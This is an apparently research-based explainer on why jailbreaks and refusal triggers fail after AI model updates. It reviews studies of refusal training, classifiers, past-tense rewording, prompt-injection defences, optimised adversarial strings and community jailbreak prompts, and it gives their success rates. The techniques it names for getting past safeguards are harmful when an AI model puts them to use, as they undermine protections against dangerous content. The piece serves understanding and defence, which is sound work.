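# Why jailbreaks and refusal triggers stop working when AI models are updated

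## Refusals, triggers and model updates

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, turn these models into assistants and train them to refuse certain requests, including requests for help with weapons and computer break-ins. People collect and reuse pieces of text that get past refusals or provoke them, but the same text may work in March and fail in June. Often the developer has replaced the model in the meantime or changed the software around it.

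### Refusals in the weights and refusals in the filter

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Developers train refusals into the weights in two stages. OpenAI describes the general process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first takes a model that has already learned from raw text and trains it on examples of ideal responses (supervised fine-tuning). In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Safety is one of several scores, along with correctness, helpfulness and whether users like the answer, and the balance between them shapes the resulting model.

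*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to refuse. In the first stage, OpenAI puts the written safety policy in front of a prompt, tells a model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompts, so that it learns to reason from the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, OpenAI rewarded older models such as o3 for refusing correctly.

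In this procedure, the model learns which requests to refuse from examples rather than from a list of forbidden requests, and the boundary it learns can fall in odd places. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition electrically. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that asked a little more bluntly how to do it. The wording alone determined whether o3 answered, and jailbreaks exploit this kind of weakness.

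OpenAI changed how it rewards responses when training GPT-5. Each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets a low one. OpenAI trained the model to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without the operational detail, and refusing with an offer of alternatives. This makes it harder to test whether an old prompt still works, because testers must decide how to count a general answer that neither gives the forbidden information nor refuses outright.

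A refusal can also come from outside the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate model, usually smaller, that reads inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it rates as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a clear example. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released together in June 2026, share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards. The same prompt can therefore be refused on Fable 5 and answered on Mythos 5.

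Anthropic can also replace a classifier far faster than it can train a new model. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and before the end of June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding. Some over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one) is deliberate, because Anthropic already sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology classifier by rewriting the rules behind it and retraining it to let more benign questions through.

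Programmers who use Claude through its programming interface (API) can often tell what kind of refusal they received. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's block comes with a machine-readable label, a "stop reason" set to "refusal", while a refusal written by the model itself comes as ordinary text. Input that fails a validation check produces an error code. Anyone who saves only the reply's text loses this information.

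### The two kinds of trigger

A trigger is a reusable piece of text that reliably changes whether a model refuses. The effect must be reliable because models generate text partly at random, so almost any phrasing will occasionally coincide with a changed answer.

A jailbreak trigger makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One of the simplest is an added instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). The idea is that a model that starts by agreeing will tend to keep complying. Other triggers wrap the request in a story or encode it.

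A refusal trigger, unlike a jailbreak, makes a model refuse a task it would otherwise do. The clearest example is a test string that Anthropic published, which made Claude's API return a refusal. Programmers needed it to check that their software handled refusals. But anyone could paste the string into a web page or a file, and a Claude session that read it would stop. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Anthropic had patched this behaviour as of May 2026.

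When a jailbreak trigger stops working, the developer benefits, as does anyone the forbidden answer might have harmed. The person who relied on the trigger loses out and learns this at once, because the model starts refusing. A refusal trigger that stops working hurts whoever planted it, such as a site owner who wanted Claude to leave certain pages alone. That person may not find out for months, because the failure happens in a stranger's conversation, where the model does the work it was asked to do and nobody has a reason to report it.

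Some refusal triggers are accidental. A harmless phrase can set off a block every time because it falls inside a classifier's safety margin. When the developer fixes this, nearly everyone benefits.

### What a model's name refers to

It can be hard to tell whether the developer has changed anything, because the name on the screen may not identify one fixed model. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own name, which traditionally includes a date. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays consistent. An alias is a convenience name that points to a snapshot, and the developer can switch it to a different one. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company's aliases typically moved to the newest snapshot within a week of its release.

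The format of a Claude model ID no longer reliably shows whether it is an alias or a frozen snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a frozen snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates starting with that generation.

A model's behavior can change even when the user stays on the same snapshot. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given name will not change, but it does not promise this for the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities). It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, and tells programmers who notice a stable model behaving differently that a change in this infrastructure is the most likely cause. Such differences are probably no concern for most uses, but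 a minor change to a classifier can stop a text from working if the text depends on the classifier missing it or catching it. Anthropic has said that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience.

The model behind a consumer product's label can change even more freely. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it entered ChatGPT in May 2024, all under the same name. The last, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model flatter its users. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Somebody who typed the same sentence to "GPT-4o" every morning that week could have reached the old model, the new model, the new model under different instructions, and then the old model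 again. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The fault had nothing to do with refusals, but a change to refusals can reach users in the same ways.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record many smaller shifts of this sort. In June 2025 the company withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini after less than a week because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem and, by mistake, also shortened a setting it had meant to leave alone. It corrected this in February. When it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued with newer models. From autumn 2025, ChatGPT also sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model, so the text of a message could determine which model answered it.

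In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) borrow two terms from software engineering for such changes. An *upgrade* is a new version that replaces an old one, as when OpenAI followed the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 with gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. An *update* is a smaller change within a version that keeps its name. They write that OpenAI emails its customers about updates but makes some without notice, so they tested the models offered as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024.

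The distinction between upgrading to a new model and changing an existing one is useful, but the same change can count as either. Until 16 February 2024, the plain name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to a snapshot from June 2023, and afterwards it pointed to one from January 2024. A programmer who compared the two snapshots by their dated names was studying an upgrade, while one who kept using the plain name received the same upgrade as an unrequested change to a familiar product. In the broad, everyday sense, both are updates, as is any other change a developer makes to a model's weights, filters, instructions or interface. Any of these changes can disable a trigger.

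### Counting successes

Showing that a trigger has weakened requires measuring how well it worked before. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which in its simplest form is successes divided by attempts. If a tester sends a jailbreak prompt 200 times and gets the forbidden answer 30 times, the rate is 15%.

Researchers often measure success per request instead of per attempt. Suppose a tester tries each of ten forbidden requests ten times with the same trigger, and twelve of the hundred attempts succeed, spread across six requests. The success rate is 12% per attempt, but 60% if a request counts as broken once any of its ten attempts has worked. Both figures are correct, and published work calls both the attack success rate.

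The gap widens quickly with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a roughly 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that their jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, compared with 31% for a rival method. However, their method counted as successful if any of 392 sampled responses to a request succeeded, while the rival method had only one response per request.

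A trigger can have the same single-attempt success rate on two models but different success rates over repeated attempts. Suppose it succeeds in 20% of single attempts on both. On the first model it always works for a fifth of the requests and never for the rest, while on the second it has a 20% chance with every request. After ten attempts per request, it will have worked at least once for 20% of requests on the first model and 89% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made a model's word choice more random. The average single-attempt success rate hardly changed except at the highest settings, but more requests came to have a small chance of success, and the success rate over many attempts rose.

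With enough attempts, a trigger may not even be necessary. Nguyen and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak, and none succeeded in their baseline run. When they asked for 100 responses to each unchanged request, every request produced at least one response that was judged a success. The judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is a success) was a crude rule that checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, so this result certainly overstates the attack's success. With another language model as the judge, scoring the responses for specific and convincing content, the figure was 50%.

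A trigger can also seem to have stopped working by chance. One that succeeds on 30% of attempts will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, even if nothing has changed. Five refusals in a row after a new release are therefore weak evidence that the developer has patched it.

A trigger may stop working because the model has new weights, or because the old weights are now behind a new classifier, as happened with Amazon's technique in June 2026. The person using it may also have reworded it slightly or now give up after three tries instead of thirty, or a tester may have switched to a stricter judge. These all look like the same refusal from the outside, so the refusal alone doesn't show whether the model, the software around it, the attacker or the measurement changed.

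## How an update makes a trigger fail

An update can disable a trigger in at least six ways, and a developer can combine several of them in one release. Some changes disable only one string. Others affect a whole family of wordings, and several also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Training against known prompts

Popular jailbreaks circulate in public, so a developer can collect them and add them to the training data with a refusal as the correct response. A reusable jailbreak usually has a wrapper (a story, a role to play, or a set of rules) and a gap where the user puts the request. If the training examples put many different requests in the same wrapper, the model can learn to refuse any prompt that uses it, because the wrapper is what the examples have in common.

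Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, carried out a small version of this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their jailbreak rewords a harmful request as a question about how people did the same thing in the past, without any fixed wrapper text. They produced 394 such rewordings of 50 harmful requests and paired each with the same one-line refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations and trained the model on them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then tried 20 rewordings of each of 50 other requests on the trained model, and counted the attack on a request as successful if GPT-4 judged that any of the 20 had worked.

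| Share of refusal examples in the training mix | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack no longer worked, even on requests absent from the training data. The model had learned to refuse the pattern, but it had also become much more reluctant in general. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it on 100 harmless requests that shared topics with the harmful ones, and it refused 22% of them. They kept the number of refusal examples constant and varied the number of ordinary conversations, so the 61% in the last row comes from a model trained on few examples of being helpful.

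The trade-off does not have to be that bad. With the mildest mix, the attack still worked on 24% of requests and the over-refusal rate was 6%. Both rates are lower than those of Meta's Llama-3 8B, which were 27% and 19%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off further, though a developer in a hurry may not have that data.

This kind of training can also be narrow. R2D2 is an open model trained specifically to resist machine-optimised attack strings. The past-tense attack succeeded on 98% of requests to it, the highest rate among the models tested, although R2D2 also answered an unusually high share (23%) of the same requests when asked directly.

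A tester can check whether a model is reacting to a jailbreak's wrapper or to the request inside it by putting something harmless, such as "1 + 1", in the old wrapper. If the model still refuses, but answers the original harmful request in a new wrapper, the developer has probably trained against the known prompt or blocked it with a filter.

### Covering more phrasings

Developers can also broaden safety training without targeting a particular jailbreak. Whether this disables a trigger depends on why the trigger worked, and researchers commonly give two explanations.

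Some jailbreaks exploit *competing objectives*. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals are usually compatible. But when a harmful request tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", continuing the text and following the instruction both conflict with refusing. Such a trigger fails when further training makes the model prioritize refusal.

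The other is *mismatched generalization*, where the model's abilities extend further than its safety training. A model learns to read many languages, codes and styles from raw text, but the examples that teach it to refuse cover far fewer. It may therefore answer a request it should refuse if the request is in a form that it understands but the safety examples lack. This trigger fails when the developer adds examples in that form, or adds examples varied enough that the model also refuses in forms they don't cover.

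The past-tense attack is a simple example of mismatched generalization. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one in the past tense up to 20 times. GPT-4o answered 1% of the requests when asked directly, 57% after one rewording, and 88% within 20. The 88% figure is based on GPT-4 judging whether each attack succeeded. It drops to 65% with Llama-3 70B as the judge and 73% with a rule-based judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B.

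Rewriting requests in the future tense worked less well. GPT-4o complied with 61% of these requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only 5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons. The safety training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or the models may treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about a plan. In their training experiment, adding past-tense examples fixed the problem, but this result fits both explanations. The new examples could have filled a gap in the data or corrected a tendency to treat questions about history as harmless.

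All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how a current model responds to the past tense. The tests still show that it is hard to predict how far safety training will generalize. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusals learned through common training methods tend to generalize from one language to another, but in their tests refusals did not generalize from one tense to another.

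If a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests across a whole form of phrasing, unpublished rewordings should fail along with the famous jailbreaks. The model should still answer harmless questions in the same form if its training included enough of them.

### Surface features and false refusals

In the past-tense tests, the wording of a request mattered more than its content. Reliance on wording also causes refusals of harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in defences against prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in a model's input to override the ones it should follow.

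Developers build many of these defences by training on prompts with the label "harmless" or "attack". Write *x* for a prompt, *z* for its label and φ(*x*) for some surface feature, such as whether the prompt contains a certain word. Li and colleagues describe the risky case as

*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose that nearly every attack in the training data contains the word "override" and hardly any harmless example does. The word then predicts the label very well, and the model can keep its training errors low by rejecting whatever contains it. (Intent presumably determines the correct label, so the inequality makes sense only for intent as far as the model can detect it.)

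Li and colleagues tested five external filters and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models in their original form and with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign, trained into the weights. They report in their abstract that one inserted token raises false refusals by up to 50%, but their detailed results support a weaker claim. According to the appendix, they used 113 harmless prompts with three attack-associated words each. They compared these with a separate collection of several thousand ordinary harmless prompts.

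The large rises came from two of the external filters. ProtectAIv2 wrongly flagged 13.8% of the ordinary prompts and 53.9% of those with the trigger words, and LakeraGuard's rate went from 9.1% to 58.5%. The rates for the language models with trained-in defences rose by at most about 16 percentage points, and the rate for Mistral with SecAlign did not rise. For the language models, a "refusal" in this test meant answering yes when asked whether a prompt was an injection attempt, not declining to do a task.

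The two collections contain different prompts, so the gap between them may not come from the trigger words alone. In a better test, Li and colleagues removed the three words from the 113 prompts and ran the filters again. ProtectAIv2's rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and LakeraGuard's only from 58.5% to 47.7%. The words therefore account for about 30 percentage points in one filter and 11 in the other, which is a lot for three harmless words but well short of 50 points for one.

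A text's position can also act as a surface feature. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and checked whether the models answered both. On general-knowledge questions, the original Llama-3 failed to answer the second question 4% of the time. The version with StruQ failed to answer it 90% of the time, although it rarely missed the first. Part of this effect may be intended, because the Llama prompts put the second question in a field that StruQ trains models to treat as data, with less authority than the instructions. But the Mistral prompts had no such field, and Mistral with SecAlign also failed on 90% of second questions, up from 2%. These figures include replies that merely broke off, because any reply without a recognisable answer was counted as a refusal.

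A refusal that depends on a word therefore blocks innocent text that contains the word and misses harmful requests that avoid it. The past-tense results are consistent with this. The attack did worst on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that these requests contain more telltale words. A developer can weaken the dependence by training the model on harmless prompts that look like attacks, so that the word no longer predicts whether a prompt is labeled harmful. Such an update would disable refusal triggers built on the word. It might also stop a jailbreak that worked by avoiding the word, if the model now relied more on meaning.

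Models contain information about harm that goes beyond wording. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on a small open model called Falcon-Mamba-7B. They tested it on harmful and harmless prompts with matching sentence structure and wording. Given one of each at random, the probe scored the harmful prompt higher 99% of the time. A classifier that used only surface features did so 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The probe's figure was 78% on the hardest category of prompts when they left that category out of its training.

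Detecting harm and refusing requests seem to be partly separate processes inside the model. Bosco and Srinivasan found that strengthening the signal that best detects harm did not control refusals, but a different signal did: the average difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. A model may therefore detect that a request is harmful and still answer it, which limits how much an update can achieve by improving detection.

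### Models that recognise the trick

A newer model may be better at working out what a request is for. A jailbreak that presents a dangerous question as fiction or a classroom exercise works only if the disguise changes how the model interprets the question. If the model recognizes the disguise, the jailbreak fails, even if the developer has never come across it before.

An update can also make a refusal trigger fail. Someone might hide text about weapons in malware, hoping that a model asked to analyse the file will refuse. This works only if the model confuses what the file contains with what the user wants. If an updated model can tell the two apart, it can mention the weapons text and finish the analysis.

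Better reasoning does not guarantee this result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. With up to 20 past-tense rewordings per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% of those to o1-mini. In successful cases, the visible summary of the model's reasoning typically included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about the past. Many of the answers were less useful to an attacker than the percentages suggest. Some gave general advice on writing an article when the request was for the article itself.

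An update that makes a model more capable can even make a trigger start working. A request in an obscure code is useless against a model that cannot decode it. If the next model can decode it but its safety training contains nothing in that code, the request may get through for the first time. This is another case of mismatched generalization, because the model's abilities have grown faster than its refusals.

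The strongest sign that a model has recognized a trick is a reply that names the disguise, or one that points out planted text and carries on with the task. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model trained by its developer on that exact trick could write the same reply, and a tester who sees only the output can't be sure which explanation is right.

### Changes outside the weights

A trigger can also fail while the weights stay the same, as when Anthropic put a new classifier in front of Fable 5. Filters have blind spots too, which can resemble the model's. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models, OpenAI's input filters blocked 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. The pair had no access to the filters and had not tried to get around them. If OpenAI had then improved the filters to catch both tenses equally, the past-tense trigger would have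 become much less effective without any change to o1.

Whether a tester notices such a change depends on how many attempts each request gets. Take an imaginary trigger that always works on the model itself, so that only the filter can stop it. If the filter blocks 27% of attempts, the trigger succeeds 73% of the time, and an update that raises the blocking rate to 78% cuts this to 22%. Over 20 independent attempts, though, the chance of at least one success is still

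1 − 0.78^20 ≈ 99%

If attempts were independent, a tester who counts a request as broken when any of 20 attempts succeeds would see almost no difference. In practice, a filter that blocks a request once is likely to block similar versions of it, so the drop would be larger. The single-attempt rate is still the more sensitive measure.

Some triggers depend on a feature of the interface. For example, a few interfaces let a programmer write the first words of the model's reply, so an attacker can begin the reply with agreement instead of asking the model to do so. If the developer withdraws the feature, every trigger that needs it fails at once, usually with an error message that is unrelated to how readily the model refuses.

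Block labels and error codes, where the developer provides them, are the best evidence for this mechanism. Without them, a tester can check whether the same trigger stopped working on several of the company's models on the same day, since unrelated models are unlikely to change together unless they share a filter or an interface. The underlying weakness may well remain, so the old trigger can come back if the developer later loosens the filter or offers the model without it.

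### A new refusal policy

Sometimes the developer changes what the model should refuse, or what a refusal should look like. Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's reward scheme for GPT-5 as a shift from judging the intent behind a request to judging the safety of the answer. The older approach was poorly suited to dual-use questions, whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses, and it failed easily when users hid their intent.

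Many jailbreaks use a story or an academic pretext to make a request look innocent, but this does not make dangerous instructions in the answer any safer. GPT-5's training penalized unsafe answers, with larger penalties for more severe content. A model trained with penalties on its answers should therefore be harder to fool by disguise alone. Accidental refusal triggers should also weaken, because a model that can answer the safe part of a request no longer has to refuse outright when a phrase makes an ordinary chemistry question sound sinister.

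OpenAI's results support the argument about disguises, but only indirectly. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on dual-use questions and more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in much more than their refusal training, but OpenAI reports that controlled internal experiments gave similar results. However, the company was testing its own method, and dual-use questions are not the same as jailbreaks.

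A search for stock refusal phrases, such as apologies, can count a safe partial answer as a successful jailbreak because the answer contains none of those phrases. The measured attack success rate can therefore rise even as the model becomes safer.

Developers need not follow OpenAI's approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting a model's responses while it runs, also calls refusal-centred safety potentially shallow and brittle. But its aim is for the model to refuse the same requests as before, while explaining each refusal and offering something constructive. A jailbreak might still fail against such a model, but a phrase search that identifies refusals by their curt apologies might count the reply as a success.

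Developers also change their policies on individual topics. If a developer decides to allow a type of question that its model used to refuse, nobody needs a jailbreak for it, and a refusal trigger that relied on the topic stops working. The clearest way to test for a policy change is to ask the question without the trigger. If that response has changed too, the cause is how the model handles the subject, and the trigger may have had nothing to do with it.

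### Strings fitted to one set of weights

The triggers discussed so far are mostly readable sentences that a person could write. Others come from a computer search and often look like gibberish. The attacker needs a model whose weights are available. The program appends a string to a harmful request, calculates which changes to the string would make an agreeing reply more likely, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. If θ stands for the model's weights and *s* for the string, the search tries to maximise

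*P*(agreeing opening | request + *s*; θ)

An update changes the weights from θ to θ′, but the search did not optimize the string for θ′. The string may therefore fail even if the developer has never seen it and made no safety changes. A new model may also split text into tokens (the short chunks a model reads) differently, so the same characters become a different token sequence.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested optimised strings across 13 open models and found that a string found on one model did not consistently work on others. Researchers had previously believed that such strings were universal. The result makes it plausible that an upgrade to a substantially new model will break an optimised string. It is weaker evidence about small updates, because the paper compared different models rather than successive versions of one.

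Smaller changes may leave such an attack partly intact. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* studied images optimised to jailbreak models that can read pictures. The images transferred with partial success in only two settings, between models with the same starting point and slightly different training data, and between different training stages of a single model. Optimising an image against a larger group of very similar models made it work better on a chosen target. The paper contrasts these results with earlier evidence that text attacks transfer, so the findings may not apply to strings.

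Andriushchenko and Flammarion took strings that other researchers had optimised on Vicuna, an open model, and tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% to GPT-4o. The past-tense attack's success rate, scored by the same judge, rose from 47% to 65%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that newer models can be patched against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. That may be right, but nobody had optimised these strings on either OpenAI model, so the drop doesn't show why GPT-4o resisted them. OpenAI might have trained it against strings of this type, or its weights might resemble Vicuna's less than GPT-3.5 Turbo's do.

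If an optimised string stops working after an update but readable jailbreaks still work, the string may no longer fit the updated model, or a filter may be catching gibberish. A tester can check for a filter by attaching a different meaningless string to a harmless request and seeing whether it is blocked.

### Signs and side effects

| Mechanism | What an outside tester may observe | Likely side effect |
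|---|---|---|
| The developer trains against a known prompt or blocks it | The model refuses the old wrapper even around a harmless request, while a new disguise may still work | More refusals of harmless requests on related topics or in the same format |
| Safety training covers more phrasings | Published and unpublished rewordings fail together, while harmless questions in the same form get answers | Some over-refusal if the training included too few harmless examples |
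| The model recognises the trick | The reply names the disguise, or mentions planted text and carries on with the task | New abilities can open new gaps, such as codes that the older model could not read |
| A classifier or interface feature changes | Block labels or errors appear under an unchanged snapshot name, sometimes on several models at once | More false alarms or lost features, with the weakness in the weights still there |
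| The refusal policy moves | The plain request, without the trigger, also gets a different response, often a partial answer | Counts based on refusal phrases become unreliable |
| An optimised string loses its fit | The string fails while readable jailbreaks still work and harmless gibberish passes | None on harmless requests from the loss of fit itself |

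## What tests on successive versions found

Several research groups have run the same attacks on successive versions of a model and compared the results. The most detailed tests cover OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024. Those models are long out of date, but one GPT-3.5 snapshot changed so abruptly that the tests give a good idea of what OpenAI had done to it. Two tests published in 2026 cover more recent models.

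### Community jailbreaks on GPT-3.5

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts into "communities" of similar texts and took five prompts from each of the 11 major ones. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 forbidden questions and sent every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded only if the response answered the question; general remarks about the subject did not count. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller communities.

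They compared three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. The figures are success rates per attempt.

| Snapshot (2023) | Questions without a jailbreak | 55 major prompts, average | Best major prompt | 129 other prompts, average | Best other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

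Almost nothing changed between the March and June snapshots, so a new snapshot alone did not break prompts written in ordinary language, even though many of them had been public for months. But on the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 major prompts (70.9%), including those that had worked best before, succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts.

The rate for questions without a jailbreak looks high because Shen and colleagues based their questions on OpenAI's usage policy, which at the time also restricted political lobbying and legal and financial advice. The March snapshot answered 97% of the lobbying questions when asked directly, but only 5% of the questions about illegal activity. The overall rate for direct questions hardly moved in November, so OpenAI had probably not made the model more reluctant to discuss these subjects. The change must therefore have been in how the model responded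 to the jailbreak prompts.

Shen and colleagues put harmless questions such as "what is the result of 1 + 1" into the jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. The November snapshot still refused, so it was reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks. Their test can't show whether this safeguard was in the model's weights or in a separate filter.

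The table also shows that by November the old jailbreak prompts had, on average, become refusal triggers. The November snapshot answered 41.6% of the questions when they were asked alone, but only 10.3%, about a quarter as many, when they were asked inside one of the major jailbreak prompts.

Tests with altered prompts suggest that the safeguard relied heavily on exact wording. When Shen and colleagues added random typos to 5% of the words, the success rate of the best prompt rose from 48% to 78%, and with typos in 10% of the words it rose to 86%. Translating prompts into Chinese and back, or having another model reword them, also raised success rates. The refused sum has another possible explanation, because many of these prompts tell the model to ignore its rules or behave immorally, and a model might refuse that instruction whatever question follows, even if it had never seen the text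 before. But a model that refused for this reason should also refuse a misspelt copy, so the typo results count against this explanation.

Rewording did not fully restore the prompts' effectiveness, though. Depending on the method, the average success rate for the major prompts rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, still below the rate for questions with no jailbreak. It took an average of seven to ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original rate, so some of the gain may come from having several tries.

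Three prompts from the smaller communities still succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the November snapshot. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts. If OpenAI had gathered popular jailbreaks and trained or filtered against them, it could easily have missed rare ones. Shen and colleagues found that some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and that one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. They don't say whether the two successful Discord prompts had been kept private, and the third was on a public site.

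### The switch of February 2024

In November, the plain name gpt-3.5-turbo still pointed to the June snapshot, so prompts that had failed on the newest version could keep working under that name until OpenAI switched it three months later.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (later retitled *JailbreakRadar*), were testing the plain names every two weeks when the switch came. Their full study covers 17 attack methods and 160 forbidden questions, ten in each of 16 categories. The repeated tests used only methods that work without access to a model's weights. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, answered yes to three questions: whether the response added anything to the forbidden question, gave what the attacker wanted, and contained any of the requested content. On a sample of 640 responses, GPT-4 agreed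 with the majority of three human annotators 95% of the time.

When gpt-3.5-turbo moved from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 snapshot, every attack except one became less successful. Three popular community prompts largely stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise a request by encoding it or translating it into a language with little safety data. The exception was PAIR, in which one language model writes a jailbreak, another scores the target's response, and the first revises its attempt. Two related methods also held up fairly well. TAP works like PAIR but discards unpromising attempts before sending them, and GPTFuzz randomly changes jailbreaks written by people.

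The difference makes sense if OpenAI had targeted known texts, because a community prompt is the same text every time, while PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz can produce wordings that OpenAI has never seen. This explanation also fits the earlier result with typos. But Chu and colleagues compared only the versions before and after the switch, which skipped the November snapshot. Their results therefore don't show whether the January snapshot kept November's safeguard or had a different one.

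GPT-4 was much steadier over the same period, with small declines for only two attacks. The plain name gpt-4 pointed to the same June 2023 snapshot throughout, so this steadiness is expected and is not evidence that GPT-4 was better protected. It does make the GPT-3.5 result more convincing, because a change in the questions or the judge would probably have affected both models.

Chu and colleagues also saw small fluctuations in both models while the snapshot names stayed the same, and they suspect that OpenAI made minor updates. That is possible, but the margins of error on their main results for these two models range from about 1 to 11 percentage points, and fluctuations of that size would appear without any update.

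### Three versions of Llama

The same study also compares three successive Meta models of similar size, though this comparison gets less attention. The models are Llama 2 (7 billion weights), Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (8 billion each). Anyone can download these models, so nobody can quietly change them between tests. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
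|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| AIM (community prompt) | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Developer mode v2 (community prompt) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Question encoded in Base64 | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Base64 plus instructions on opening and style | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Question translated into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| LAA (template plus a searched-for ending) | 88% | 88% | 55% |

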